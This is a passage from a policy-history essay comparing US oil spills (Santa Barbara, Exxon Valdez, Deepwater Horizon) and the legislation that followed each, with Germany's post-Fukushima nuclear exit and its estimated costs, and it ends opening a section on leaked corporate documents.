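The drug laws of 1938 and 1962 followed disasters that struck while a bill was already waiting in Congress. Oil spills fit this pattern less consistently. The 1969 spill off Santa Barbara was the smallest of the three best-known American spills, yet people often credit it with starting modern environmental law. The Exxon Valdez spill of 1989 ended an almost fifteen-year dispute in Congress over who should pay for spilled oil. The Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010 was by far the largest, and the disaster killed eleven workers, but Congress passed no major safety law in response.

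### The Santa Barbara blowout

People in Santa Barbara, California, had objected to offshore drilling for decades before the blowout, and the federal government opposed them as much as the oil companies did. In the mid-1960s the Supreme Court confirmed that the seabed more than three miles from the Californian coast belonged to the federal government. President Lyndon Johnson's administration wanted to lease it to help pay for the Vietnam War and social programmes.

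Local officials asked the Interior Department for a moratorium on leases and, when it refused, for a wider buffer zone and a year's delay. *The Santa Barbara Oil Spill and Its Effect on United States Environmental Policy* (Spezio, 2018) describes how J. Cordell Moore, the official in charge, dismissed these requests. He offered only a small buffer zone, which he knew would cost the companies and the government nothing, and assured residents that no oil could seep into the sea. His assistant noted privately that the department would rather not "stir the natives up".

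On 28 January 1969 workers for Union Oil were finishing their fifth well from Platform A, about six miles offshore, when oil and gas rushed up the hole. They dropped the drilling pipe back down and closed steel blocks over it, which stopped the flow for a few minutes. The trapped pressure then split the soft seabed, and oil came up through five cracks that nobody could cap. *50 Years Ago, A California Oil Spill Turned Beaches Black* (Hamilton, 2019) notes that the government had allowed Union Oil to line the well with less steel casing than federal rules normally required. Better reinforcement might have prevented the spill.

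Estimates of the spill's size vary. Spezio gives 22,000 to 220,000 gallons a day for ten days, or 2.2 million gallons at most. UC Davis School of Law's *Commemorating a Major Environmental Disaster* (2019) gives 80,000 to 100,000 barrels, or about 3.4 to 4.2 million gallons. The oil killed no people, but it killed some 3,500 seabirds and an unknown number of seals, sea lions and dolphins.

For weeks, the network evening news showed blackened beaches and dying birds, which many families watched on new colour televisions. Pollution in industrial cities such as Gary, Indiana, had never received such coverage. In the introduction to *The Santa Barbara Oil Spill of 1969* (2018), Spezio attributes the difference partly to who lived there. Santa Barbara's residents were "largely rich, white, and Republican", and other well-off families who had moved away from the factories now saw that pollution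 could reach them too.

Richard Nixon had been president for eight days when the spill began. The historian Peter Alagona told Hamilton that wealthy Republicans in Santa Barbara had helped to elect him. Alagona thinks that Nixon, though not an environmentalist, saw a winning issue at a time when the Vietnam War was dividing the country. Nixon also expected to face Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine or Senator Henry Jackson of Washington at the next election, both Democrats with strong records on the environment. On 21 March he walked along an oiled beach and said that the spill had "touched the conscience of the American people".

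The Interior Department suspended drilling in the federal part of the channel after the blowout, but lifted the suspension on 1 April, eleven days after Nixon's visit. A local group called Get Oil Out! gathered tens of thousands of signatures for a permanent ban and won over both of California's senators, but Congress never passed one. The residents' money and connections got them hearings and a presidential visit, but not the ban, which would have deprived the companies of their leases and the Treasury of its income.

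### Where the National Environmental Policy Act came from

On 1 January 1970 Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act, usually called NEPA, which many accounts describe as the spill's main result. The Act made every federal agency prepare a "detailed statement" before taking any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The statement had to cover:

- the action's effects on the environment;
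- any harm that the agency could not avoid if it went ahead;
- the alternatives;
- the relation between short-term use of the environment and its long-term productivity; and
- any resources that the action would commit irreversibly.

These documents became known as environmental impact statements. An agency must assess the likely damage before it decides, but it does not have to choose the least damaging option. If NEPA had been in force in 1967, the Interior Department would have had to publish an assessment of how drilling might affect the Santa Barbara Channel and consider alternatives, such as selling fewer leases, but it could still have sold them all.

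Spezio argues that the spill was the catalyst for the Act. Jackson had made little progress with a similar bill in 1968, when the Johnson administration did not support it and few of his colleagues thought it urgent. He introduced a new version on 18 February 1969, three weeks after the blowout, and drew evidence for it from hearings on the spill. Stewart Udall, who had approved the leases as Johnson's Interior Secretary, called the decision a "conservation 'Bay of Pigs'", a reference to the failed invasion of Cuba, and testified that nobody in his department had dissented. The Senate passed Jackson's bill in July without opposition, and the House passed its own version in September by 372 to 15.

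The sequence is less impressive because Jackson had introduced a similar bill before the spill. The Senate Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs, which he chaired, described his 1969 text in *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (1969) as "substantially the same measure" as one from 15 December 1967, and traced some of its ideas to a bill of 1959. Members of both houses met to discuss a national environmental policy in July 1968, and the U.S. Congress published its *Congressional White Paper on a National Policy for the Environment* (1968) that October. Spezio herself says that Jackson already planned to reintroduce his bill early in the next session.

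The bill Jackson introduced after the spill provided for research and for a council to advise the president, but it did not contain the impact statement either. At a hearing in April, the political scientist Lynton Caldwell urged Jackson to add a provision to force agencies to act, and Jackson's staff wrote a clause requiring officials to make a "finding" that they had considered the environment.

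*Reconsidering NEPA* (Daniels, Follett and Salzman, 2021) shows that Muskie and his staff then replaced the finding with the detailed statement. Jackson's staff had expected findings of about two pages. Muskie's staff feared that an agency would use a finding to declare the damage justified, leaving critics little to challenge in court, whereas they could challenge a detailed statement for leaving things out. Muskie also insisted that agencies consult other departments and that the public be able to read the results.

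The spill played some part in this change. Muskie's aide Leon Billings sent him a memo that used Santa Barbara as an example of how an agency might "find" that other considerations outweighed the risk and so protect itself. As with the elixir deaths of 1937, the disaster's influence on the law's wording is easier to see than its influence on whether the law passed. But Muskie had other reasons to intervene. He was Jackson's rival for the presidency, thought Jackson had deceived the Senate, and wanted to protect his own committee's control of pollution law.

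The bill also passed more quietly than one would expect if strong public pressure had been behind it. Jackson told the Senate majority leader that its effects would be minor, and got it through during routine morning business with no more than seven senators in the chamber. Afterwards he put a statement in the record calling it the most significant natural resources measure Congress had ever considered.

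The press barely noticed the Act. Dreyfus and Ingram (1985), in *The National Environmental Policy Act*, recall that when Nixon signed it, the New York Times referred to Jackson as the sponsor of a pollution control bill. Daniel Dreyfus had helped to draft the impact statement clause as an aide to Jackson. He and Ingram write that the public had no general awareness of environmental ideas while Congress was considering the Act, and that this awareness came with Earth Day in April 1970. Very few people were following the bill, but the claim that there was no general awareness may be too strong. Polls cited by Spezio found that the share of Americans who thought water pollution was serious where they lived rose from 35 per cent in 1965 to 74 per cent in 1970.

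I have found no sign in these accounts that the oil industry fought it either.

Jackson's committee reported broad support from business and labour over the previous decade. The bill imposed duties on federal agencies, not companies, and its sponsors did not explain to interest groups what it might lead to. Most of the resistance came from the White House, which preferred a council of its own cabinet members, and from Wayne Aspinall, a Colorado Democrat who chaired the House Interior Committee. Aspinall added a clause declaring that the Act changed no official's responsibilities. The clause would have made the Act ineffective, but negotiators softened it.

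The White House eventually gave way. Russell Train, a senior Interior Department official, argued there that the bill would pass overwhelmingly anyway, according to a passage from his memoir quoted by the Federal Highway Administration. One congressional aide later said Congress would have rejected the bill if it had understood what it was doing.

The spill may well have sped up NEPA's passage, and it gave the sponsors a vivid example. But neither the idea nor the original bill came from the spill, and the industry had not been blocking either. NEPA is therefore not a case of the public overcoming the oil companies, although the law caused them trouble later.

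That trouble began in 1971, when a federal appeals court ruled that judges must hold agencies strictly to the Act. Environmental groups used the Act to delay a pipeline that oil companies wanted to build across Alaska. In 1973, with fuel running short, Congress exempted the pipeline from further review under the Act. Jackson himself favoured limiting the lawsuits. Congress otherwise left the Act almost unchanged until 2023, when it set page limits and deadlines for impact statements. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to the agencies that write these statements.

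### What did restrict the industry after 1969

Muskie's own bill on water pollution is a better example of a spill overcoming resistance. Spezio writes that state governments and corporate lobbyists had frustrated federal water pollution laws for decades, and major bills had failed in 1967 and 1968. Muskie had already scheduled a hearing when the well blew out, and he changed the agenda to question the head of Union Oil.

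The Water Quality Improvement Act became law in April 1970. It made the owner of a ship or platform pay for the government's clean-up of a spill, even without proof that the owner was at fault, up to $14 million for a ship and $8 million for a platform. Daniels and colleagues say in a note that Muskie's bill died in conference, but its main provisions passed under a House bill number.

The firmest limits on drilling came from California, which controlled the seabed within three miles of its shore. In 1969 the state stopped granting new oil leases there, and in 1994 it made most of that policy permanent by law. After the legislature refused to pass a law protecting the coast, voters passed one in 1972 that created a commission to control coastal development. From 1981 to 2008 Congress used annual spending bills to prevent new federal leases off parts of the US coast, beginning with California.

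These limits applied only to new leases, so companies with existing ones kept pumping. The limits lasted partly because public opposition to drilling in the state was steady. The Los Angeles Times' *Latest oil spill echoes 1969, but with less of the political fallout* (2015) reports that Californians had consistently opposed more offshore drilling in polls since 1984, and quotes a political scientist who thought supporting it was bad politics for either party. State legislators could oppose new wells with little political risk because California had a long coastline to protect and its economy did not depend on offshore oil. Presidents also had to consider the national fuel supply, and in November 2025 the Interior Department proposed selling leases off California again.

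### Exxon Valdez and the deadlock over liability

The Alaskan pipeline ended at the port of Valdez, where tankers collected the oil. Just after midnight on 24 March 1989 one of them, the Exxon Valdez, ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound and spilled about 11 million gallons. Nobody died in the grounding, but the oil spread along some 1,300 miles of coastline and killed perhaps 250,000 seabirds. Journalists had an obvious culprit in the captain, who had been drinking in port and had left the bridge before the ship struck.

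Since the mid-1970s, Congress had been trying to replace a patchwork of laws on who pays for oil spills. The main federal law made shipowners repay the government's clean-up costs up to $150 per gross ton, a measure of a ship's volume. The owner of a 100,000-gross-ton tanker owed at most $15 million, unless the government could prove wilful negligence or misconduct. That law did not compensate fishermen for lost catches. Shipowners could also use an 1851 law to limit many private claims to the value of the vessel after the accident, which might be almost nothing if the ship was wrecked.

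There was wide agreement that the country needed a single law. The main dispute was over whether it should preempt state laws, as it has since become in bills on AI. Many coastal states had written their own liability laws, some with no upper limit. Oil and shipping companies would accept a federal law and a fund to compensate victims if these replaced the state laws. They also wanted the United States to join international agreements that capped shipowners' liability.

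The House passed several bills that overrode state law, but the Senate would not accept them. George Mitchell of Maine, who had once worked for Muskie and had taken over his seat, was one of the firmest opponents there. Each side preferred the existing patchwork to the other side's bill, so it stayed in place.

Federal preemption had already blocked one attempt to make tankers safer. Washington State passed a law in 1975 that required large tankers in Puget Sound to have features such as double bottoms or use tugs. The Supreme Court struck down the design rules in 1978 because federal law already governed tanker design.

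The Exxon Valdez spill made the companies' position on preemption very hard to defend. A member of Congress who voted to override state law could now expect an opponent to accuse him of protecting Exxon from Alaska. The Senate, where Mitchell was now majority leader, passed a bill 99 to 0 in August 1989. In November the House voted to leave state liability laws in place.

The two chambers took until the following summer to settle the rest, including the international agreements and the design of tankers. Further accidents kept the policy window open, though most would have closed by then. In June 1989 three vessels spilled oil in Rhode Island, the Delaware River and Texas within about a day. In February 1990 oil from a tanker fouled the shore at Huntington Beach in southern California. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act that August with no votes against it, and President George H. W. Bush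 signed it almost seventeen months after the grounding.

The Act changed both the design of ships and the rules on payment:

- New tankers had to have double hulls, and owners had to retire their single-hulled ones in stages between 1995 and 2015.
- The limit for a large tanker rose to $1,200 per gross ton and now covered private losses as well as clean-up. For a tanker of 100,000 gross tons, that raised it from $15 million to $120 million.
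- The operator of an offshore well had to pay all clean-up costs, plus up to $75 million in other damages.
- These limits did not apply if the company had been grossly negligent or had broken a federal safety rule.
- A fund financed by a tax of five cents a barrel would pay up to $1 billion per accident where the company did not.
- Operators had to prepare plans for the worst spill they could have.
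- States could keep their own liability laws and set higher limits or none.

The companies lost on preemption, the issue over which they had held up a law for more than a decade, but they got a long time to replace their ships. The new liability limits were low compared with the cost of a large accident, since Exxon spent more than $2 billion on cleanup. In 2000 the Supreme Court held that the clause protecting state law covered liability but not state rules on how crews operate tankers.

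Congress did not restrict drilling in the Act, and oil continued to flow through the pipeline to Valdez. But the spill helped block new drilling. In March 1989 a Senate committee had approved a bill to open the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge in Alaska to oil companies, and the bill's supporters gave up on it after the spill.

### Deepwater Horizon and the bill the Senate never took up

On 20 April 2010 gas surged up a well in the Gulf of Mexico that BP was preparing to close off and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing eleven workers. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves and steel blades on the seabed, failed to seal the well, and oil escaped for 87 days. Spezio cites the federal estimate of 210 million gallons, about nineteen times the Exxon Valdez spill and at least fifty times the one at Santa Barbara. A judge later put the figure at about 134 million gallons, roughly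 twelve times the Exxon Valdez spill.

The Interior Department had approved BP's plan for the well without a detailed review under NEPA, because it classed such wells as unlikely to do serious harm. The agency responsible, the Minerals Management Service, collected federal revenue from offshore oil and also policed drilling safety. Officials in Santa Barbara had complained of the same conflict of interest in 1969.

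Congress argued mainly over the $75 million liability limit set in 1990. BP had to pay for the whole clean-up, but the limit applied to other losses, and the spill had closed fisheries and emptied hotels along the Gulf coast. In May Senator Robert Menendez of New Jersey tried to raise the limit to $10 billion without a formal vote, a procedure that any one senator could block. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska blocked it, arguing that only the largest companies would then be able to drill.

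On 30 July 2010 the House passed a bill by 209 votes to 193, with almost all Republicans against it. The bill would have removed the limit on damages and set stricter standards for wells and blowout preventers. It was already pending when the spill happened, but its sponsor, Nick Rahall of West Virginia, had introduced it in September 2009 to overhaul federal leasing. The House added the main spill provisions after the disaster.

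The Senate never took it up. The Democratic leader, Harry Reid, had his own bill to remove the limit, but he needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and his party and its allies held 59 seats. Two Democrats from oil-producing states, Mary Landrieu of Louisiana and Mark Begich of Alaska, also objected to unlimited liability. Reid called off the vote in early August, and in November the Republicans won control of the House.

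BP had meanwhile made changing the limit seem less urgent. In June, under pressure from the White House, the company agreed to set aside $20 billion for claims and said it would not rely on the $75 million limit. This helped the people it paid, but it also meant that voters never saw BP use the limit to refuse a ruined shrimper's claim, which would have been a strong argument for changing the law. A smaller company might have neither the money nor the will to make such an offer.

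The government could do more without Congress. Scientific American reported that Interior Secretary Ken Salazar had ordered a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling and called for new standards. A federal judge blocked the moratorium in June, Salazar issued another in July, and he lifted it in October. The Interior Department did not grant the first permit for the kind of drilling it had halted until the end of February 2011. Many Louisiana politicians had opposed the moratorium from the start because it put rig workers and their suppliers out of work, even though the state had suffered some of the worst damage from the spill.

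Salazar also split the Minerals Management Service into separate agencies for selling leases, enforcing safety and collecting revenue. The Interior Department tightened its rules on well design and safety management in 2010, and in 2016 issued a broader rule on controlling wells and testing blowout preventers. The Trump administration loosened parts of that rule in 2019, and the Biden administration restored some of them in 2023. Companies had to follow these rules while they were in force, but a new administration could rewrite them without a vote in Congress. In 2014 the Interior Department raised the limit on damages to about $134 million, but only to adjust for inflation.

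Congress did pass one substantial law about the Deepwater Horizon spill, in 2012. It directed 80 per cent of certain fines to the Gulf states for restoration and economic recovery. Republicans from those states supported it, and it imposed no new requirements on the oil industry.

### Comparing the three spills

| | Santa Barbara | Exxon Valdez | Deepwater Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil spilled | 4.2 million gallons at most | About 11 million gallons | About 210 million gallons (federal estimate) |
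| Deaths in the accident | None | None | 11 |
| Proposals already pending | Environmental policy bill from 1967; repeated water pollution bills | Liability bills since the mid-1970s | Leasing bill from 2009, mostly on other matters |
| Division between the parties | Slight | Slight | Sharp |
| Local dependence on oil | Some, alongside tourism and research | High for state revenue, but many towns lived on fishing | High for jobs and revenue |
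| Main result in Congress | NEPA; limited liability for clean-up | Oil Pollution Act | No major law on safety or liability |
| Local oil production | Drilling resumed after about two months | Continued | First permit to resume deepwater drilling after about ten months |

The size of a spill does not determine whether Congress acts. Lack of publicity cannot explain its failure to act in 2010 either, since live video from BP's underwater cameras showed the oil escaping for weeks and the company's chief executive was vilified nationwide.

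The comparison gives more support to Kingdon's point about having a proposal ready. By 1989 members of Congress had argued over oil liability for so long that they mostly had to settle a few known disputes. In 2010 they had to write new provisions on well safety and liability within three months, before an election. But the liability bills had been ready for years before the Exxon Valdez ran aground, so a ready proposal was not enough by itself. Raising the liability limit from $75 million to $10 billion also takes very little drafting, so lack of preparation cannot fully explain why Menendez failed.

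The cost of a measure to oil-producing places also seems to matter. Nobody from an oil state voted against the final Oil Pollution Act, even though Alaska's government depended largely on oil revenue. Much of the Act's cost fell on shipowners, who had up to 25 years to replace their tankers. Unlimited liability for wells would have fallen directly on companies drilling in the Gulf, and Landrieu and Begich opposed it despite their party's wishes. Their opposition suggests that local dependence on oil had some effect apart from party. Party also had an effect, because Republicans from states with no offshore oil voted against the House bill.

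Three cases are too few to show which of these mattered more. Deepwater Horizon happened in the region most dependent on offshore drilling, but also when the parties were furthest apart, unemployment was high and an election was a few months away. The Los Angeles Times pointed out that there was less left to fix when a small spill happened near Santa Barbara in 2015. This was also partly true of Deepwater Horizon, because the laws passed after the earlier spills already let the government make BP pay heavily. In 2015 BP agreed to pay federal, state and local governments about $20.8 billion, even though Congress had never changed the limit on damages.

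## Fukushima and Germany's decision to give up nuclear power

After the drug scandals and the oil spills, legislators set conditions on an industry or made it pay for damage, and the industry kept operating. Germany went further and closed all its nuclear reactors after the March 2011 accident at the Fukushima plant in Japan, although the reactors were profitable and the accident had harmed nobody in Germany.

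Regulation tries to reduce a technology's risks while keeping its benefits, whereas abandoning the technology gives up both and leaves the country with the costs and risks of whatever replaces it. A German government had already agreed with the nuclear companies to end nuclear power a decade before Fukushima, even though one would expect an industry to fight abolition much harder than regulation, since it can adapt to most rules but not to its own abolition.

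### The phase-out of 2002 and its reversal

The German anti-nuclear movement began with people who lived near planned reactors. In 1975, 28,000 protesters occupied a building site at Wyhl, in the south-western state of Baden-Württemberg, and stopped construction. According to Clean Energy Wire's *The history behind Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2021), the movement was one of the main forces behind the founding of the Green party in 1980. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which spread fallout over much of Germany, strengthened the movement, and no new commercial reactor started up in the country after 1989.

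The Greens entered the national government in 1998 as the junior partner of the Social Democrats. Two years later the government reached a "nuclear consensus" with the four big utilities (E.ON, RWE, EnBW and Vattenfall), and it became law in 2002. The law banned new reactors and limited how much more electricity each existing one could generate, based on an average working life of 32 years. A reactor had to close once it reached its limit. The law set no fixed closing dates, but the last reactor would have closed in about 2022.

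The companies had accepted this deal but had good reason to hope it would not last. Angela Merkel, then leader of the opposition Christian Democrats (CDU), called it a "destruction of national property", and her party promised to revoke it. If the CDU did so, any reactor with some allowance left might gain years of extra life. From 2006 the utilities applied to move allowances from newer reactors to old ones that had nearly used up their own, and the environment ministry refused. In the summer of 2010, when Merkel was governing with the pro-business Free Democrats, the heads of all four companies joined other executives in full-page newspaper advertisements against an early exit and a planned tax on nuclear fuel.

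The utilities still had to pay the tax, but in December 2010 parliament extended the operating lives of the seven oldest reactors by eight years and of the other ten by fourteen. About 40,000 people had protested in Berlin that autumn. Olson's theory would not predict such protests from a diffuse public, but people living near a reactor or a waste site have more at stake than an ordinary consumer, and the Greens gave them a permanent organisation.

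### From the accident to the last closure

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the cooling systems at Fukushima, and three reactor cores melted. Germany's extension of reactor lifetimes had been law for about three months when Merkel suspended it on 14 March. The suspension was for three months, and the next day the government ordered the seven oldest reactors to shut down for the same period. An eighth was already out of service.

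Baden-Württemberg was due to vote on 27 March. Its CDU premier, Stefan Mappus, had been a prominent supporter of longer reactor lives and had recently bought 45 per cent of EnBW for the state. Three days before the election, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* published leaked minutes of a meeting with business leaders, in which the economics minister, Rainer Brüderle, appeared to attribute the moratorium to the coming elections. He said the minutes misquoted him. The Greens doubled their share of the vote to 24 per cent and took the premiership from the CDU, which had governed the state for 58 years. A bitter dispute over a new railway station in Stuttgart also helped the Greens, so we can't attribute the whole result to Fukushima.

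If the moratorium was an election manoeuvre, it failed, yet Merkel still made the closures permanent. She told parliament in June that she had accepted the remaining risk of nuclear power because she had not expected it to become real in a country as technically advanced as Japan. She may well have been sincere, but the CDU also still had a reason to settle the issue, because it was losing voters to the Greens over it.

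The government took advice from two bodies. The Reactor Safety Commission, a panel of technical experts, found that German reactors were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and power failure. An ethics commission of academics, clergy and politicians, with no members from the nuclear operators, considered whether Germany should keep running the reactors at all. It concluded that a complete exit was possible within a decade, according to *The nuclear phase-out in Germany*, an account by BASE, the federal office for nuclear waste.

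On 30 June the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, approved the exit by 513 votes to 79. The Left party voted against it because it wanted a faster one. Eight reactors never restarted, and the law set closing dates between 2015 and the end of 2022 for the other nine. After Russia invaded Ukraine and cut gas supplies, parliament let the last three run until 15 April 2023 but did not allow them new fuel.

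Fukushima's effect looks large or small depending on the baseline. Compared with the law of December 2010, the exit took away an average of twelve years' production from each reactor. But it also restored the production allowances of 2002, under which the last reactor would have closed at about the same time anyway. The main additions to the 2002 rules were fixed closing dates and the immediate closure of the oldest reactors.

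### What the utilities lost and recovered

E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall challenged the exit as an expropriation. EnBW did not, and World Nuclear News' *Court backs German utilities' compensation claim* reports that the Green-led government of Baden-Württemberg by then held the stake in the company that Mappus had bought.

In *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), the Federal Constitutional Court ruled for the companies on two points. The fixed shutdown dates would prevent two of them from using up their 2002 allowances, and all of them might have made investments in the few months when they could rely on the extension. But the court held that the state owed nothing for cancelling the extension, because Parliament had granted it as a political decision and the companies had given up nothing in return. It also held that the exit was not an expropriation, because the state had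 not acquired the reactors.

The companies had also argued that Fukushima revealed nothing new about German reactors. The court agreed but held that parliament could close the reactors anyway. It said that with such a dangerous technology, lawmakers may give weight to "events that only change the public's awareness of the risks".

In 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that parliament's first attempt to fix the law was inadequate. The government and the utilities reached a settlement in March 2021, worth about €2.43 billion according to the German government's *Compensation for the phaseout of nuclear power*. Vattenfall's share was €1.43 billion, RWE's €880 million, EnBW's €80 million and E.ON's €42.5 million, according to the nuclear news agency NucNet (2021). Vattenfall also dropped its case before an international tribunal. The utilities received much more, over €6 billion in refunds,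 after the constitutional court struck down the nuclear fuel tax in a separate case in 2017.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) suggest in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* that two things may have softened the four companies' opposition in 2011. The fuel tax would have taken much of the profit from the extra years, and the companies also owned coal and gas plants, which earned more once the reactors closed. The economists estimate that operating profits fell by $1.6 billion a year at nuclear plants and rose by about $0.7 billion at coal plants, though not all of that gain went to the four companies.

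### Why Germany and not France, Britain or Japan

Other governments learned of the accident on the same day and drew different conclusions.

| Country | Nuclear share of electricity in 2010 | Policy before the accident | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Just under a quarter | Phase-out law, with closures postponed | Closed every reactor by 2023 |
| France | About three-quarters | Keep and build reactors | Set a target of 50 per cent in 2015 and later dropped it |
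| Britain | About a sixth | Build new reactors | Reviewed safety and kept its plans |
| Japan | Just under a third | Build new reactors | Stopped them all, created a new regulator, restarted some from 2015 |

The availability of substitutes for nuclear power explains part of the pattern. France got three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear plants and could not have replaced it in a decade. Germany could run its coal and gas plants for longer hours, and its links to the European power market made the first closures possible, according to *Green governments* (2020), a study of Baden-Württemberg. Japan has no power lines to its neighbours and had to buy expensive imported fuel. Jarvis and colleagues cite research which found that higher electricity prices in Japan led people to use less energy, which increased deaths in very cold weather.

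But Britain relied on nuclear power less than Germany did and kept its reactors, so substitutes cannot fully explain Germany's decision. Both of Britain's main parties wanted new reactors and the Greens had only one seat in parliament, so ministers who supported nuclear power had little to fear from voters. In Germany, by contrast, the CDU had just lost one of its safest states to an anti-nuclear party.

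France provides some evidence that a Green party matters. In late 2011 the French Greens made an electoral pact with the Socialists, who then won power and adopted the 50 per cent target. This was a much weaker commitment than Germany's, and the government admitted in 2017 that it could not meet the deadline.

The 2002 law mattered because it gave Merkel a ready proposal when the policy window opened. Her government only had to cancel its own extension and add dates to a plan that the utilities had once accepted. But the law's effect is hard to separate from the influence of the anti-nuclear movement and the Greens, who were largely responsible for it. I think the movement and the Greens are the most important part of the explanation, and that substitutes for nuclear power made it affordable to give them what they wanted.

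As with thalidomide, the country with the most victims did not make the most drastic change. Japan evacuated about 150,000 people after the accident but kept nuclear power and regulated it. In 2012 a government led by the Democratic Party planned to give up nuclear power by the end of the 2030s, but it lost an election that December to the Liberal Democrats, who dropped the plan. By the end of 2025 utilities had restarted fourteen reactors under stricter safety standards.

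### What the closures cost

The best-known estimate of the cost comes from the same paper by Jarvis and colleagues. Germany was building wind and solar power quickly while it closed reactors, so comparing coal use before and after 2011 would be misleading. Coal output stayed roughly constant between 2010 and 2017, and the economists estimated how far it would have fallen if the reactors had stayed open.

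They trained a machine learning model on about 4.5 million hourly records of how much power plants produced, together with demand, weather, fuel costs and the characteristics of each plant. The model then predicted every plant's output from 2010 to 2017 twice, once with the closures and once with the closed reactors running at 80 per cent of capacity. The difference between the two predictions gives the effect of the exit. For deaths from air pollution, the calculation is roughly:

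*extra deaths = sum over all plants of (extra output × pollution per unit of output × deaths per unit of pollution near that plant)*

The exit removed 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year, about 38 per cent of what the reactors would otherwise have produced. Hard coal plants replaced more than half of this electricity, and imports, gas and brown coal replaced most of the rest. Wholesale electricity prices rose by about 4 per cent and carbon dioxide emissions from power plants by 13 per cent. The extra pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year. Valuing each life at $7.9 million, the economists put the cost of these deaths at $8.7 billion a year, out of a total cost of $12 billion for the exit.

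Jarvis and colleagues checked their estimate of the cost of the deaths against readings from air pollution monitors near the plants, and got $4.3 billion. They call the two figures remarkably consistent, but that seems too strong because one is half the other. In the version they published in 2022, the total cost was €3–8 billion a year, still mostly from the deaths.

Other estimates vary even more. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a preprint, puts the avoidable deaths at 5,800 and the avoidable emissions at 230 million tonnes. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by WePlanet, a campaign group that supports nuclear power, puts them at 24,000 deaths and 950 million tonnes up to March 2026. The estimates depend heavily on what one assumes the reactors would have replaced.

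Renewables, not coal, filled the gap left by the closed reactors, as defenders of the exit say, but those renewables could have replaced coal if the reactors had kept running. A better argument for the exit is that Germany would have built fewer renewables without it. The government did raise its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 30 to 35 per cent after the decision. Deschenes and his co-authors (2022) allow for this in *Out of phase* and still find that coal and imports made up most of the lost nuclear output.

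The other defence is that the exit prevented accidents and waste. The environment minister, Steffi Lemke, said in a statement from the economics ministry (BMWK, 2021) that the exit "makes our country safer". Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that Fukushima will cost Japan between $330 billion and $750 billion over forty years. If an accident in Germany would cost the higher amount, and the closures cost $12 billion a year, they would pay for themselves by preventing one such accident every 62 years. With about nine reactors closed on average, that is one for every 560 years of reactor operation. If the closures cost €3 billion a year, it would be one for roughly every 2,000. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for some 14,500 years in total and had two accidents on that scale, or one every 7,250 years.

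By this rough arithmetic, the closures cost more than they saved, by a factor of about thirteen using the higher cost estimate and less than four using the lower one. Someone could reasonably disagree if they think a worst-case accident in a densely populated country could be several times as bad as Fukushima.

Few Germans saw the closures as harmful at the time, and 81 per cent supported them in a 2015 survey. Deschenes suggests that people can picture a nuclear accident but cannot trace a death from air pollution to a particular power plant. The families of people who die this way don't know they have anything to organise against, and neither do patients who miss out on a drug that no company developed.

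### The debate in 2025 and 2026

The energy crisis changed public opinion, although the estimates of deaths had not. In April 2023, as the last reactors closed, 59 per cent of respondents to a poll for the broadcaster ARD thought the exit was wrong. The CDU promised before the 2025 election to look into restarting reactors, but its coalition agreement with the Social Democrats left this out. In January 2026 the CDU chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called the exit a serious strategic mistake.

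In March 2026 the far-right party Alternative for Germany proposed in parliament that Germany restart its nuclear plants, according to the Taiwanese news agency CNA (2026). Veterans of the anti-nuclear movement opposed the proposal. Former plant managers told the government in a June letter that a restart was feasible, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). Euronews' *Kernenergie* (2026) reports that the think tank R21 called for a larger role for nuclear power in November. Even Robert Habeck, the Green minister who oversaw the last closures, has said on a podcast that the reactors could have supplied extra electricity cheaply, according to the news.de article *Robert Habeck*.

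Germany is also losing influence as a model. In 2024 a representative of Spain's clean energy companies cited Germany to defend her country's plan to close its reactors. Pro-nuclear parties won Spain's election in late November 2026, though Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) stresses that voters had many other concerns.

A German restart would be much harder than the reversal of 2010, which needed only a vote because the reactors were still running. Crews are now dismantling them, and in October 2025 RWE blew up the cooling towers at Gundremmingen. *Rückkehr zur Atomkraft*, a commentary on a study that promised a return within four years, argues that a restart would cost more than it was worth. The utilities, which campaigned hard in 2010 to save their reactors, have shown little interest in a restart. The pressure for one now comes mostly from politicians,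 think tanks and retired managers.

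## Internal company documents made public: Goldman Sachs in 2010 and Facebook from 2018

The Fukushima accident changed German policy although it revealed almost nothing new about German reactors. Internal company documents, once released, can change policy without an accident. The public knew by 2010 that banks had lost huge sums on bad mortgages, and parents were worrying about teenagers and Instagram well before 2021. In both cases the scandal came when outsiders read what staff at Goldman Sachs and Facebook had written about these problems.

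### What documents add to a harm

When a product hurts people, its maker can usually argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. A dated memo can show that managers foresaw it and kept selling the product. People then stop seeing the harm as an accident and see it as a wrong that someone committed. The best-known example is the tobacco papers of 1994, about 4,000 pages from the cigarette company Brown & Williamson, which showed that a senior lawyer there had called nicotine addictive in 1963.

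Evidence of what a company did may matter more to the public than stories about the people it hurt. Taeku Lee told Grossmann he had expected news stories about particular victims to increase support for regulation more than a plain account of the scandal would. In his survey experiments with Culpepper, the stories about victims mostly made no difference.

Documents also help people win lawsuits. Negligence is much easier to prove if the company knew of the risk, and punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim, usually require proof that it knowingly disregarded the danger. A claim of deception depends on showing that the company told the public something different from what it believed, and private emails are the obvious place to look for evidence. Lawsuits then bring out more documents because courts can order a company to hand over its records, so a leak of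 a few hundred pages can lead to the release of millions.

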